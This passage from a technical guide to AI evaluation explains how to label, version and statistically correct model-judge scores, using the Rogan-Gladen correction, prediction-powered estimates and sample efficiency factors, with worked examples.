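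The status field has five possible entries. A *predicted* value estimates an outcome that nobody has yet observed. A *judged* value is a raw judge score, and a *corrected* value is a judge score adjusted with real labels. A *measured* value comes from real measurements alone. A *superseded* value has been replaced by a later one. Because "superseded" describes what happened to a number after publication, it should be added to the original status ("judged, superseded") rather than overwrite it.

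The right label for a result depends on the outcome it is used to describe. If an agent passes the database check in 78% of conversations with a simulated customer, 78% is a measured pass rate for that simulator but only a prediction of the pass rate with the company's customers.

### What has to stay beside the number

Nine fields will not fit on a bar chart. The ones that have to stay are those that change what the number means: the target outcome, the sources of the interaction and the verdict, the status and the interval. One sentence can hold them all:

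*In real customer conversations, the agent fixed an estimated 50% of faults (40% to 60%), according to a model judge corrected with 200 engineers' checks.*

Without the correction, the headline should be "A model judge passed 60% of conversations", because "The agent fixed 60% of faults" would present the judge's opinion as a fact about customers. Similarly, a chart's axis should be labelled "share passed by model judge", not "success rate". People often copy a chart without its footnotes, but the axis title usually goes with it. Hollow markers for judged values and solid ones for measured values also help when both appear on one chart.

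The prompt, the settings and the error rates can go in a linked record. A chart of change over time also needs the judge's version, because switching judges can change the scores even when nothing else has changed.

### Tiers of evidence

Dooskin's study attaches a label to every quantitative claim. It comes from Squoosh, a company that sells this kind of prediction, and the labels also apply to its sales materials. There are six tiers:

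| Tier | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Confirmed | The researchers fixed the hypothesis and the pass mark in advance, had enough data, and the result passed |
| Replicated-directional | At least two independent runs point the same way, but no large test on new data has confirmed the result |
| Exploratory | The researchers found the result after looking at the data, or chose a threshold on the same data |
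| Inconclusive | A test planned in advance on new data had too few cases to settle the question |
| Refuted | The claim failed its test |
| Demonstrated | The software works as intended; this is not a claim about predictive skill |

An appendix lists the claims with their tiers, including the claims that failed. Quoting a number without its tier breaches company policy. The company's most favourable result, that the model does better than chance when it is confident, is labelled only "exploratory" because the researchers had tried several confidence thresholds. A follow-up with 33 predictions on new data gave a slightly negative result, which they labelled "inconclusive".

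These rules are unusually strict for a company writing about its own product, but the study's wording doesn't always follow them. It describes the finding that human experts do no better than chance at this task as "now confirmed on our corpus", although the same finding is tagged "exploratory". Assigning a tier to a result helps only if someone also checks that the surrounding text matches it.

Tiers describe how well the evidence supports a claim. A claim can be "confirmed" even if every verdict behind it came from a model, so tiers also do not replace the two-way table.

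### Fields that are only good enough for description

Vetticaden, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Reading Between The Lines*, used a numerical threshold to decide which of a judge's verdicts could count as evidence. They built a simulated witness with which lawyers can practise depositions, the questioning of witnesses under oath before a trial. A model judge scored the witness's answers, and the researchers labelled a sample themselves without seeing its scores. For each question they calculated a relative of Cohen's κ called PABAK:

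PABAK = (observed agreement − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k),

where k is the number of possible answers. A question with a PABAK of at least 0.70 counts as well validated. Between 0.60 and 0.69, the researchers use the result only if a second agreement measure supports it. Below 0.60 they publish the result for description but do not base claims on it.

In one test, a cooperative witness was asked to accept personal blame. The judge sorted the replies into five types, such as a polite refusal or a full admission, but it chose the same type as people only about 45% of the time (PABAK 0.311). The researchers therefore merged the five types into two, full admission or anything else, and agreement rose to 91.8% of 49 replies (PABAK 0.837). Their main claim, that 297 of 300 witnesses avoided a full admission, is based only on the two-type version.

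In another test, the attorney asked the same question five times. The model judge's ratings of how irritated the witness sounded were reliable the second time (0.720) but not the third to fifth times (0.410 to 0.537). In those later rounds, its ratings rose faster than people's ratings did. The researchers kept the finding about when irritation began and dropped claims about how strong it became.

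This is a good way to keep a weak measurement from becoming a headline result, but the threshold is easier to pass than it looks. The judge found only three full admissions in 300 replies. A judge that never found any would have changed at most three of the 49 verdicts that people checked, so it would still have agreed with those people on at least 42. Its PABAK would be at least 0.71, which counts as "well validated", even though it could not detect full admissions, which are what the test is about. A record should therefore give sensitivity and specificity separately instead of a single agreement figure.

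Vetticaden and colleagues also disclose details that many studies leave out. The same model, Claude Sonnet 5, played the witness and judged it, and the judge was not blinded to which test it was scoring. They left the temperature, a setting that controls randomness, at the provider's default. A record should state that the default was used and give the date, because the provider could change it.

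### Status codes in official statistics

Statistical agencies have long published estimates next to measurements. Many exchange data in SDMX, a common format that lets an agency attach a status code to every value. The codes below come from SDMX's *Code list for Observation Status* (2025), and the last column gives the suggested nearest equivalent in AI evaluation.

| Code | SDMX name | Nearest equivalent |
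|---|---|---|
| A | Normal value | Measured |
| E | Estimated value | Corrected |
| F | Forecast value | Predicted |
| V | Unvalidated value | Judged, with no calibration set |
| U | Low reliability | Judged, by a judge with a low Youden's J |
| P | Provisional value | Measured, but still open to change, such as a "resolved" case within the seven days in which the customer may return |
| I | Value imputed by a receiving agency | A missing result that an outside evaluator filled in |
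| B | Time series break | First value from a new judge |

Some of these distinctions apply well to AI evaluation. The difference between estimating a quantity that already exists and forecasting a future one matches the difference between grading and predicting. Codes E and I separate an agency's own estimate from one that another agency made to fill a gap. An AI evaluation should likewise state whether the developer or an outsider ran the judge.

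If a value has no code, users may assume that it is normal. That default is reasonable for agencies with established methods, but it works poorly for AI scores. An unlabelled AI score may well be a raw judge score, so readers should treat its status as unknown. SDMX added a code for unknown status in November 2025.

According to SDMX, its list for the status field, *OBS_STATUS*, mixes different concepts for practical and historical reasons, and a value can be both an estimate and the start of a break. Evaluators designing a record now can avoid this problem by using separate fields for how a value came about, whether it is still current and whether the method has changed.

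### A new judge starts a new series

On 6 August 2026, Artificial Analysis switched the judge for three tests in its Intelligence Index, a weighted average of test scores, to GPT-5.6 Luna. The previous judges were GPT-4o, Qwen3 235B and Gemini 3 Flash Preview. The models being tested had not changed, but Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that Muse Spark 1.2 gained 2.7 points on the index, while most models' scores moved by less than a point.

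The new scores may well be more accurate. The company says it chose the new judge for its "strong agreement with human judgment", although the announcement gives no figure. Even if they are more accurate, they aren't directly comparable with the old scores, because the two sets measure slightly different things. The switch of judge may also not explain the whole change in scores, since the same release updated a fourth test and corrected errors in its grader.

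Small changes in an index can come from large changes in its parts. If a test has a weight of 10%, its score has to move ten points to move the index by one. A team that follows a single test should therefore compare that test's scores before and after the switch.

Artificial Analysis moved all its published scores to the new version, so its current chart compares models fairly, but copies of older scores can still mislead readers. Someone who compared Muse Spark 1.2's July score with its August score would see a 2.7-point gain that had nothing to do with the model. Subtracting an average shift would not fix this, because the shift differed from model to model.

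Version numbers can warn readers of a change, but only if they reflect its size. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends three-part numbers, with the first part marking significant design changes, the second additions or adjustments, and the third bug fixes. When Artificial Analysis introduced new judges, it went only from 4.1 to 4.1.1, so a reader who ignores the third part would have missed the change. The network says in the same guidance that comparisons should always use the same graders, so a new judge should change at least the second part.

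Evaluators cannot always choose when a break happens. Artificial Analysis had replaced two judges earlier in 2026 because the old models had been deprecated. One test, AA-Omniscience, had three judges between January and August. Breaks also occur between publishers. Surge AI, which created GDP.pdf, uses a different judge from Artificial Analysis and feeds the documents to models differently. Artificial Analysis warns that the two sets of scores are not directly comparable.

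The best remedy is to regrade the old outputs with the new judge, which is possible only if the evaluator saved them. The chart can then show both scores for the changeover date, with a gap in the line and a note on the cause. SDMX has a separate code list for break reasons. If the old outputs are gone, the evaluator should start a new line and not join it to the old one.

### Do people read the labels?

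A reasonable objection is that all this makes work for the evaluator and that few people will look at it. The record so far is discouraging. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) collected 101,955 published results for 5,816 models. Of the combinations of model, test and metric, 96.5% lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test. The field for whether a model or benchmark was maintained, deprecated or superseded was always empty.

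This shows that people do not fill in labels, which needs a different solution from people not reading them. The empty field relied on developers to fill it in. Software that runs an evaluation already has the judge's version, the prompt and the date, so it can record them automatically. It can also mark old scores as superseded when the judge changes. People then only have to supply what the software cannot determine, such as the target outcome.

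Reuel and colleagues give readers a plain-language summary by default and the technical details on request. Policy staff had told them in interviews that they had little time to piece together such details. Interviewees generally liked the result, but the researchers have not yet systematically tested how people use it. The summary may also leave out too much, since it reduces the scoring details to a sentence such as "Higher scores rank higher" and the judge's configuration appears only in the technical view. A reader of the summary could miss that a model gave the verdicts, which is one of the few facts that should always appear beside the score.

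The full record can be worth keeping even if almost nobody opens it. Dooskin tested predictions against a consultancy's catalogue of 336 A/B tests, each with a recorded winner. The tests were run live with real visitors, so most people would have labelled the winners "measured". For 300 of the tests, the catalogue gave the numbers of visitors and successes for each version, and Dooskin used them to check whether the difference was statistically significant. In 148 tests, or 44% of all 336, the difference was not significant, so the recorded winner may have been ahead by chance. The other 36 tests lack those numbers, so their winners cannot be checked in this way.

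## How to correct a judge's score with real labels

Suppose an agent has handled 10,400 customer conversations, and a model judge has graded all of them. An engineer picks 400 at random and checks whether the agent solved each customer's problem. These 400 *labelled* cases form the calibration set. The other 10,000 are *unlabelled*, meaning they have only the judge's verdict.

| | Truly good | Truly bad | All labelled cases |
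|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 216 | 48 | 264 |
| Judge fails | 24 | 112 | 136 |
| Total | 240 | 160 | 400 |

The judge's sensitivity is 216/240, or 0.90, and its specificity is 112/160, or 0.70, so Youden's J is 0.60. The judge passes 69% of the unlabelled cases. The engineer's labels alone give an estimate that the agent solves 60% of problems (240/400). The standard methods of combining the labels with the judge's scores give estimates between 60% and 65%.

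### The bias of a raw judge score

Every pass is either a good case that the judge rightly passed or a bad case that it wrongly passed. If θ is the true share of good cases, then on average

raw judge score = θ × sensitivity + (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity).

Subtracting θ from both sides gives the bias:

bias = (1 − θ) × (1 − specificity) − θ × (1 − sensitivity).

The first term is the share of all cases that the judge wrongly passes, and the second is the share it wrongly fails. In the calibration set these are 12% and 6%, so the judge's pass rate of 66% is six points too high.

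*Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2024) uses this formula to show that you can infer little about a judge's bias from its agreement rate. The judge here agrees with the engineer in 82% of cases. At the same agreement rate, its bias would have been +18 points if all its mistakes had been wrong passes, and −18 points if all had been wrong fails.

Subtracting a fixed number of points from every raw score would not work either, because the bias changes with the agent's true success rate. With these error rates, it shrinks to zero as the true rate approaches 75%. If a new version of the agent raises the true rate from 60% to 70%, the bias falls from six points to two, so the raw score rises only from 66% to 72%. As long as the error rates stay the same, a change in the raw score is the true change multiplied by J.

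### The Rogan-Gladen correction

Solving the first equation for θ gives a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test:

θ = (raw judge score + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

The denominator is J. In the example, the corrected estimate is (0.69 + 0.70 − 1) / 0.60, or 65%.

Lee and colleagues recommend this correction for model judges and give its variance, which is the square of the standard error:

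variance = [p(1 − p)/N + (1 − θ)² × specificity × (1 − specificity)/n₀ + θ² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity)/n₁] / J².

Here p is the raw score, N is the number of unlabelled cases, and n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of truly bad and truly good labelled cases. The three terms in the square brackets are 0.000021, 0.000161 and 0.000158. Dividing their sum by 0.36 gives 0.00095, so the standard error is about 3.1 points and the 95% interval runs from 59% to 71%. The 10,000 unlabelled cases contribute about 6% of the variance, and the rest comes from uncertainty about the judge's error rates. Lee and colleagues also add a small adjustment for limited samples, which leaves this interval unchanged to the nearest point.

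Dividing by J magnifies every error in the numerator, by a factor of 1.67 when J is 0.60 and 10 when J is 0.10. If the raw score is lower than the rate at which the judge wrongly passes bad cases, the formula gives a negative success rate, which is impossible. This happened in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which used a judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. For one catalogue, the estimate of specificity was based on three labels, and three of the four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main result.

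Lee and colleagues' software replaces values below 0% with 0% and values above 100% with 100%. This makes the number presentable, but readers can no longer see that the original value was impossible, so a team should record that value too.

### The prediction-powered estimate

A *prediction-powered estimate* does not need separate figures for sensitivity and specificity. In its simplest form, the evaluator measures the judge's average error on the labelled cases and subtracts it from the judge's score on the unlabelled ones:

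estimate = judge mean on unlabelled cases − (judge mean on labelled cases − real mean).

For yes-or-no verdicts, the mean of the judge's scores is the share of cases it passes, and the mean of the real labels is the share that are truly good. The example gives 69% − (66% − 60%), or 63%.

Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, add a weight, λ, that controls how much the judge can move the estimate:

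estimate = real mean + λ × (judge mean on unlabelled cases − judge mean on labelled cases).

In the example, this is 60% + λ × 3 points. Setting λ = 1 gives the simple form above, and setting λ = 0 uses the real labels alone.

If the engineer chose the labelled cases at random, both judge means estimate the same quantity, so their difference is zero on average. Any λ fixed in advance therefore leaves the estimate unbiased, and the choice of λ affects only how noisy the estimate is.

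The judge passed 66% of the labelled cases but 69% of the others, so the engineer may have drawn slightly too many bad cases for the labelled sample, although chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about one time in five. The calibration set shows how far to adjust for the gap. In that set, 82% of the cases the judge passed were good, compared with 18% of those it failed. Each extra pass therefore suggests about 0.64 of an extra good case, and three extra passes per hundred suggest about two extra good cases per hundred.

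The best λ is this 0.64 with a small reduction, because the judge's mean on the unlabelled cases has some sampling error of its own. The general formula is

λ = covariance(real label, verdict) / [(1 + n/N) × variance(verdict)],

where n is the number of labelled cases. The covariance measures how closely verdicts and labels move together. For yes-or-no data, it is the share of cases that are both good and passed, minus the product of the two separate shares: 0.54 − 0.60 × 0.66 = 0.144. The variance of the verdicts is 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.2244. So λ = 0.144 / (1.04 × 0.2244), or 0.62, and the estimate is 61.9%. Angelopoulos and colleagues calculate the variance from all 10,400 verdicts, which makes λ 0.65 and gives the same estimate to one decimal place.

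λ is thus the weight that the data justify giving the judge. If the verdicts have no relation to the real labels, the covariance is zero and the judge has no influence. A perfect judge would get 0.96 here. Dorner and colleagues write the same estimate as a blend, with weight λ on the simple prediction-powered estimate (63%) and 1 − λ on the real labels alone (60%).

The variance of the tuned estimate is

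θ(1 − θ)/n + λ² × variance(verdict) × (1/n + 1/N) − 2λ × covariance/n.

In the example, the variance is 0.000600 + 0.000222 − 0.000444 = 0.000378, so the standard error is 1.9 points. The first term is the variance of the real labels alone, the second is the variance the judge adds, and the third is the variance it removes.

### Why the estimates differ

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proves that the Rogan-Gladen correction is the same formula with λ set to 1/J. In the example, 1/J is 1.67, so the corrected estimate is 60% + 1.67 × 3 points = 65%. All the corrected estimates therefore differ only in λ, the number by which they multiply the three-point gap.

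| Method | λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real labels alone | 0 | 60.0% | 2.45 | 55.2% to 64.8% |
| Tuned prediction-powered | 0.62 | 61.9% | 1.94 | 58.0% to 65.7% |
| Simple prediction-powered | 1 | 63.0% | 2.15 | 58.8% to 67.2% |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.67 | 65.0% | 3.08 | 59.0% to 71.0% |
| Raw judge score | – | 69.0% | 0.46 | 68.1% to 69.9% |

The raw score has by far the narrowest interval, but that interval leaves out the judge's bias.

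The Rogan-Gladen estimate is noisier than an estimate from the real labels alone. As λ rises from zero, the variance falls until λ reaches 0.62, then increases. At about λ = 1.24, twice the best value, the variance is the same as with the real labels alone. The Rogan-Gladen estimate has λ = 1.67, well beyond that point.

The reason is that Rogan-Gladen uses the engineer's labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. The labels also show that 60% of a random sample was good, which is direct evidence about the agent, but the method treats the judge's 69% pass rate as the only evidence about the success rate. Since a good case is only 60 percentage points more likely to pass than a bad one, the method adds five good cases per hundred to account for three extra passes. If those extra passes are partly luck, the estimate rises too much.

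### Which method is more precise

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that this pattern is general. When evaluators choose the labelled cases at random and the samples are large, the simple prediction-powered estimate has a lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen estimate unless the judge is perfect. The tuned estimate does at least as well as the simple one. For yes-or-no verdicts, it reaches the lowest variance that any standard method can achieve with the same verdicts and labels.

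Their simulations each used 2,000 cases, with judges that were right 60% to 80% of the time. The tuned method's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the simple method's. With the weakest judge, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned method's.

They also tested the methods on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers. They used 414 to 494 votes for each of three pairs of models and treated a random tenth as labelled. The two judges were weak, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. Over 1,000 random splits, the tuned method's 90% intervals were 27–30 points wide on average, compared with 35–44 for the simple method and 76–96 for Rogan-Gladen. Rogan-Gladen's intervals always included the true value, as intervals that cover most of the range from 0% to 100% usually will.

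Chen and colleagues do not compare these results with results from the votes alone. By the simple formula, 41 to 49 votes give a 90% interval about 23 to 26 points wide. The experiment is good evidence for choosing the tuned method over Rogan-Gladen, but it does not show that these judges were worth using.

In Fiedler's tests, the real labels came from an answer key. Gemma 3, a small Google model, answered multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. The judge, Mistral Large, read Gemma's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether the reasoning led to the right answer. Fiedler used a random third of the questions as the calibration set. Both corrections in the table below use the same labels, and 95% intervals are in brackets.

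| Subject | J | True accuracy | Raw judge score | Rogan-Gladen | Tuned prediction-powered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.40 | 73.8% | 77.6% | 72.0% (58.9–82.6%) | 74.2% (70.2–78.1%) |
| Biology | 0.09 | 76.6% | 69.9% | 57.5% (0–100%) | 80.6% (75.5–85.5%) |
| Law | 0.14 | 33.4% | 72.3% | 1.9% (0–37.8%) | 37.0% (32.2–42.1%) |

In law, the raw score was more than twice the true accuracy, and the Rogan-Gladen estimate was close to zero. The tuned estimate was within four points of the true accuracy in every subject, mostly because λ is small when the judge is poor, so the estimate relies on the real labels.

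Rogan-Gladen can still improve on real labels when the judge is good. Lee and colleagues show that, for a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity and an unlimited supply of judged cases, both rates must be above about 0.85. Even at 0.90, the correction beats the same number of human labels only if the true success rate is between 17% and 83%. The tuned method has no such threshold, since in large samples it is never noisier than the real labels alone, but even a good judge can add only a limited amount.

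### How the team chose the labelled cases

These comparisons all assume random selection, which is the most important assumption in this kind of correction and the one that real calibration sets most often violate. For example, teams label conversations that customers complained about, or reuse a set built to study the judge's mistakes.

The table below shows what happens when a team chooses its cases in other ways. The agent truly solves 60% of its cases, and the judge has the same error rates as before, so the raw score is 66%. The figures assume a very large number of cases, so any difference from 60% is bias.

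| How the team chose cases to label | Real labels alone | Simple prediction-powered | Tuned prediction-powered | Rogan-Gladen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 60% | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Equal numbers of good and bad cases | 50% | 56% | 54% | 60% |
| Cases the judge failed, at twice the rate of those it passed | 49% | 66% | 60% | 75% |

Rogan-Gladen is the only method that gives the right answer when the calibration set has the wrong mix of good and bad cases. It needs only the judge's error rates, which don't depend on the share of good cases. Lee and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation that kept the true success rate at 50% and varied the share of good cases in the calibration set from 25% to 75%. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased, while the simple prediction-powered estimate and the other methods they tried did not.

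This is why they prefer it despite its greater variance. Chen and colleagues, who favour the prediction-powered family, leave such shifts to future work. The two papers address different situations, so they disagree less than their recommendations suggest.

But Rogan-Gladen does worst when the judge's verdict affects which cases people label. This is common, since it seems sensible to send the cases a judge failed to a human reviewer. Reviewers then find many of the judge's wrong fails but fewer of its wrong passes. This makes the judge appear less sensitive and more specific than it is, and the corrected estimate of 75% is further from the truth than the raw score. The tuned method avoids this error in this example because the labelled cases still show the right share of good cases among passes and among fails.

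Two explanations fit the original example. If the engineer chose the 400 cases at random, the three-point gap is due to chance and 61.9% is the best estimate. Suppose instead that the labels come from last month, when the agent solved 60% of problems, and that it now solves 65%. A judge with the same error rates would then pass 69% of the new cases, as observed, and Rogan-Gladen's 65% would be right. The team can't tell which explanation is correct from the numbers alone, so it has to know how and when it chose the cases.

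A team can safely label some kinds of case more often than others if it sets each case's chance of selection in advance and records it. The team then weights each labelled case by one divided by that chance. In the last row of the table, a failed case would count half as much as a passed one, and every method's estimate would return to 60%. Chen and colleagues include the same kind of weighting in a proposed extension of their method. Cases that come from complaints can't be weighted this way, because nobody knows how likely each customer was to complain.

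### Other assumptions

The Rogan-Gladen correction assumes that the judge's error rates are the same on labelled and unlabelled cases. The proportion of good and bad cases can differ between the two sets, but a difference in what the bad cases are like may make the correction inaccurate. If long answers easily fool a judge and the unlabelled answers are longer, its specificity will be lower on them than on the labelled ones. Lee and colleagues propose estimating the error rates separately for short and long answers and then combining the results. A team that reuses labels from one system to correct another system's score relies on the same assumption.

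All the methods also assume that the real labels are correct and independent of the judge. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* showed labellers the judge's verdict on the form where they entered their own, and acknowledges that this pulls their labels towards the judge's. The judge then looks more accurate than it is, and the correction is too small, so labellers should not see the judge's verdict until they have recorded their own.

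The judge must also be the same for both groups of cases. If its version, prompt or settings change halfway through, the team should regrade every case before correcting the score.

The standard errors above treat cases as independent, but 24 attempts at one task, as in Im's experiment, carry less information than attempts at 24 different tasks. One solution is the *bootstrap*, which repeats the calculation on many random resamples of the data and measures how much the answer varies. The resampling should keep all attempts at the same task together and include the labelled cases, since they are the main source of uncertainty.

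The best λ also has to be estimated, usually from the same labels. The error in that estimate matters little with 400 labels, but with 20 it can add noise that the variance formula leaves out. A team with so few labels might reasonably fix λ in advance, using earlier data.

### Graded scores

Many judges give ratings instead of a pass or fail. The prediction-powered formulas work unchanged for ratings, because they use only means, a covariance and a variance. If a judge's ratings average 3.4 on the unlabelled cases and 3.3 on the labelled ones, and the real labels average 3.8, then with λ = 0.5 the estimate is 3.8 + 0.5 × (3.4 − 3.3) = 3.85. The Rogan-Gladen correction does not extend to ratings as directly, because it uses sensitivity and specificity, which describe yes-or-no verdicts.

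A single λ treats each extra point from the judge as the same increase in real score, which is often wrong. The difference between a 4 and a 5 may be much larger than the difference between a 2 and a 3. The estimate is still unbiased if the labelled cases are random, but it is less precise than it could be. A better method is to calculate the average real score of the labelled cases at each rating, then weight these averages by how often the judge gives each rating overall. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge whose top rating covered work far better than the number implied. All the corrections produced reliable intervals, but those from separate averages or a flexible curve were narrowest. Separate averages need enough labels at every rating, so a team may have to merge rare ratings.

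Removing the bias from a judge's average rating takes few labels. In *Two Ways to De-Bias an LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), the judge's ratings averaged 3.02, against a reference average of 3.78. With as few as 100 labelled cases, all four correction methods brought the average within 0.08 of the reference. The paper notes that this is an easy test, because a method could pass it by reporting the overall average. The result is therefore evidence that the corrections work, but not that the judge's ratings contributed anything.

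### When the error rates are known only within bounds

A team with a rough idea of its judge's error rates, perhaps from earlier work on similar cases, can use that knowledge in *maximum likelihood* estimation. This method finds the values of the true success rate, sensitivity and specificity that together make the observed counts most probable. Without limits on the error rates, it is as precise in large samples as the tuned prediction-powered method, and it also gives 61.9% in the example.

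Shen and colleagues' *constrained maximum likelihood* method limits sensitivity and specificity to set ranges, so a small calibration set can't produce an implausible error rate that distorts the estimate.

Knowing the judge's error rates would make the estimate much more precise. If the team in the example knew that sensitivity was exactly 0.90 and specificity exactly 0.70, the estimate would be 64.5%, with a standard error of only about 0.7 points. But if the team assumed a specificity of 0.75 when the truth was 0.70, the estimate would be about 67%, with an equally small standard error. More data would not remove this error. Shen and colleagues show that setting wrong limits on the error rates causes a lasting bias, while the precision gained from setting limits shrinks as the samples grow. Setting limits is therefore most useful when labels are scarce.

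They also show that an error in the assumed sensitivity matters more when failures are rare, because most cases are then good, and that an error in the assumed specificity matters more when failures are common.

In their experiments, Shen and colleagues calculated the ranges from the labelled cases rather than from outside knowledge, choosing each range so that it had a 75% probability of containing the true rate. In the example, this gives roughly 0.87 to 0.92 for sensitivity and 0.66 to 0.74 for specificity. The unconstrained solution already lies inside both ranges, so the limits do not change it.

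Shen and colleagues' correction method can help when labels are few. They tested two versions by estimating how often a classifier mislabelled toxic comments and how often a chatbot gave unsafe answers. The first version reduced the *mean squared error* (the variance plus the square of the bias) by up to about 9% compared with the tuned prediction-powered method and similar ones, roughly the same reduction as 10% more labels would give. The second version groups cases by how confident the judge is and uses separate error rates for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on the first task and over 30% on the second, with the largest gains when labels were few.

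These gains come from a few datasets, and the researchers acknowledge that their theory does not cover ranges calculated from the same labels as the estimate. With several hundred random labels, the tuned method is simpler and performs nearly as well. With only a few dozen labels, or good outside evidence about the judge, the limits are worth trying. A team that uses them should report the ranges and repeat the calculation with wider ones to see how much the answer changes.

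## How many real labels to collect and what the judge adds

In the 400-case example, the engineer's labels alone gave a standard error of 2.45 points, and adding the judge reduced it to 1.94. Without the judge, the engineer would have had to label about 635 conversations to be that precise. The judge's verdicts on the 10,000 unlabelled cases were therefore worth about 235 real labels.

### The sample efficiency factor

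Dorner and colleagues measure a judge's contribution with the *sample efficiency factor*:

factor = variance with real labels alone / variance with the judge added.

In the example this is 0.000600 / 0.000378, or 1.59, so 400 labels do the work of about 635.

The factor depends on the correlation ρ between verdicts and real labels. Its square is the share of the variation in the real labels that the verdicts account for:

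ρ² = covariance² / (variance(real label) × variance(verdict)) = 0.144² / (0.24 × 0.2244) = 0.385.

The variance of the tuned prediction-powered estimate then has two parts:

variance = θ(1 − θ) × [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/M].

As before, θ is the true success rate and n is the number of real labels. M is the number of cases the judge has graded, including the labelled ones. Increasing M shrinks only the second part. The first part comes from variation that the judge's verdicts do not account for, so only more real labels can shrink it.

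With unlimited verdicts, the second part disappears and the factor reaches its maximum of 1/(1 − ρ²). Here that maximum is 1.63, so the 400 labels are equivalent to 650. With verdicts on only 1,000 unlabelled cases, they would be equivalent to about 550. Increasing the number of unlabelled cases with verdicts from 10,000 to a million would add the equivalent of about 15 labels.

Only a very good judge gives a large factor. A factor of 2 requires a ρ² of 0.5, and a factor of 10 requires 0.9. Im's main judge passed nearly everything, and its ρ² against the database check was about 0.02. With that judge, 400 labels would give about the same precision as 410 labels without it.

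### Why a judge can at best double the labels

Dorner and colleagues proved that if a judge's rate of agreement with the real labels is no higher than the success rate of the system it grades, the factor cannot exceed 2, however many verdicts the judge gives.

Suppose a system succeeds in 90 cases out of 100 and the judge is also right in 90. In the most favourable arrangement, the judge catches all ten failures but also fails ten of the successes. Its passes are then always right, but only half of the 20 cases it fails are real failures. The verdicts leave a variance of 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 unexplained, out of a total of 0.09, so ρ² is 0.44 and the factor is 1.8.

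A step in the proof shows that this limit is, in general, twice the system's success rate. It is 1.2 for a system that succeeds 60% of the time and approaches 2 only as the success rate nears 100%.

The other half of the proof shows that no unbiased correction can be more precise than the tuned estimate. Dorner and colleagues calculated how much information the labels and verdicts carry about the success rate, the sensitivity and the specificity, then applied the Cramér-Rao bound, a standard limit on how precise an unbiased estimate can be. The bound equals the variance of the tuned estimate, which agrees with Chen and colleagues' large-sample result for the same estimate.

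The theorem applies when labels and verdicts are pass or fail, the team chooses the labelled cases at random, and the judge agrees with the real labels at least half the time. Dorner and colleagues proved a similar limit for judges that give probabilities, but only for the tuned estimate.

The most important condition is that the judge is no more accurate than the system. This is plausible when judging a task is about as hard as doing it, but many answers are easier to check than to produce. If the judge makes half as many mistakes as the system, the limit rises to 4, and if it makes a tenth as many, to 20. For an agent that solves 60% of its cases, a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.98 would give a factor of about 12.

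In the running example, the judge is right in 82% of cases and the agent solves 60%, so the factor-of-two limit does not apply. If the agent improved to solving 90% and the judge's error rates stayed the same, the judge would be right in 88% of cases and the limit would apply. The factor would fall from 1.63 to 1.32.

### Tests of the limit and ways around it

Dorner and colleagues' experiments used models from 2023 and 2024, so they are now mostly of historical interest. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the factor for pass-or-fail verdicts exceeded 2 only when the best judges graded Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared chatbots' answers, the factor was always below 2.

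Newer judge models do not necessarily give larger factors. In Im's 2026 experiment, GPT-5.6 Sol, judging without the policy document, agreed with people in 74% of cases, while the agents handled about 57% correctly. The judge was more accurate than the agents, but its factor was only about 1.3. Fiedler's 2026 figures imply factors of about 1.2 in maths and almost exactly 1 in biology and law. None of these estimates is close to 2, though they come from modest samples.

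A team can avoid the limit by relaxing one of its conditions. Shen and colleagues' constrained method allows some bias to reduce variance, so a theorem about unbiased estimates does not apply to it. A team with plenty of old labels can train a specialised judge that is more accurate than the system. A team can also label more of the cases the judge is likely to get wrong, instead of choosing cases uniformly at random.

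In *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025) combined the last two approaches. They estimated how often GPT-4 beat Claude 2.1 on Chatbot Arena prompts, using a small Gemma 3 model trained on comparisons between other models. For a typical error of five points, their method needed about 40% of the budget required with expensive ratings alone. But the expensive ratings came from Gemini 1.5 Flash, not from people, and the small model had been trained to predict Gemini's ratings. A judge may be much worse at predicting human opinions.

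A team can also add more judges, but it needs labels to learn how to combine them. *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels* (2026) recommends adding a judge only if there are enough labels both to fit the larger panel and to check that it is better.

### Why an agreement rate is a poor guide

You can infer little about a judge's usefulness or bias from its agreement rate. The judges below all have 90% agreement. The factors are calculated for an unlimited number of verdicts.

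| True success rate | Judge's behaviour | Raw judge score | Bias (points) | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | All mistakes are wrong passes | 70% | +10 | 2.8 |
| 60% | All mistakes are wrong fails | 50% | −10 | 3.0 |
| 60% | Equal numbers of each | 60% | 0 | 2.7 |
| 90% | Passes everything | 100% | +10 | 1.0 |
| 94.7% | Passes 94.7% of cases at random | 94.7% | 0 | 1.0 |

The last judge has high agreement and no bias, but its verdicts are worthless. We would need real labels to know that its raw score was right, and those labels would give an equally good estimate without the judge.

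Because the bias could be as large as ten points in either direction, a judge with 90% agreement on each of two systems could rank them in the wrong order even if their true success rates differ by nearly 20 points. Agreement would have to exceed 99% on both systems to guarantee the right order when they are two points apart.

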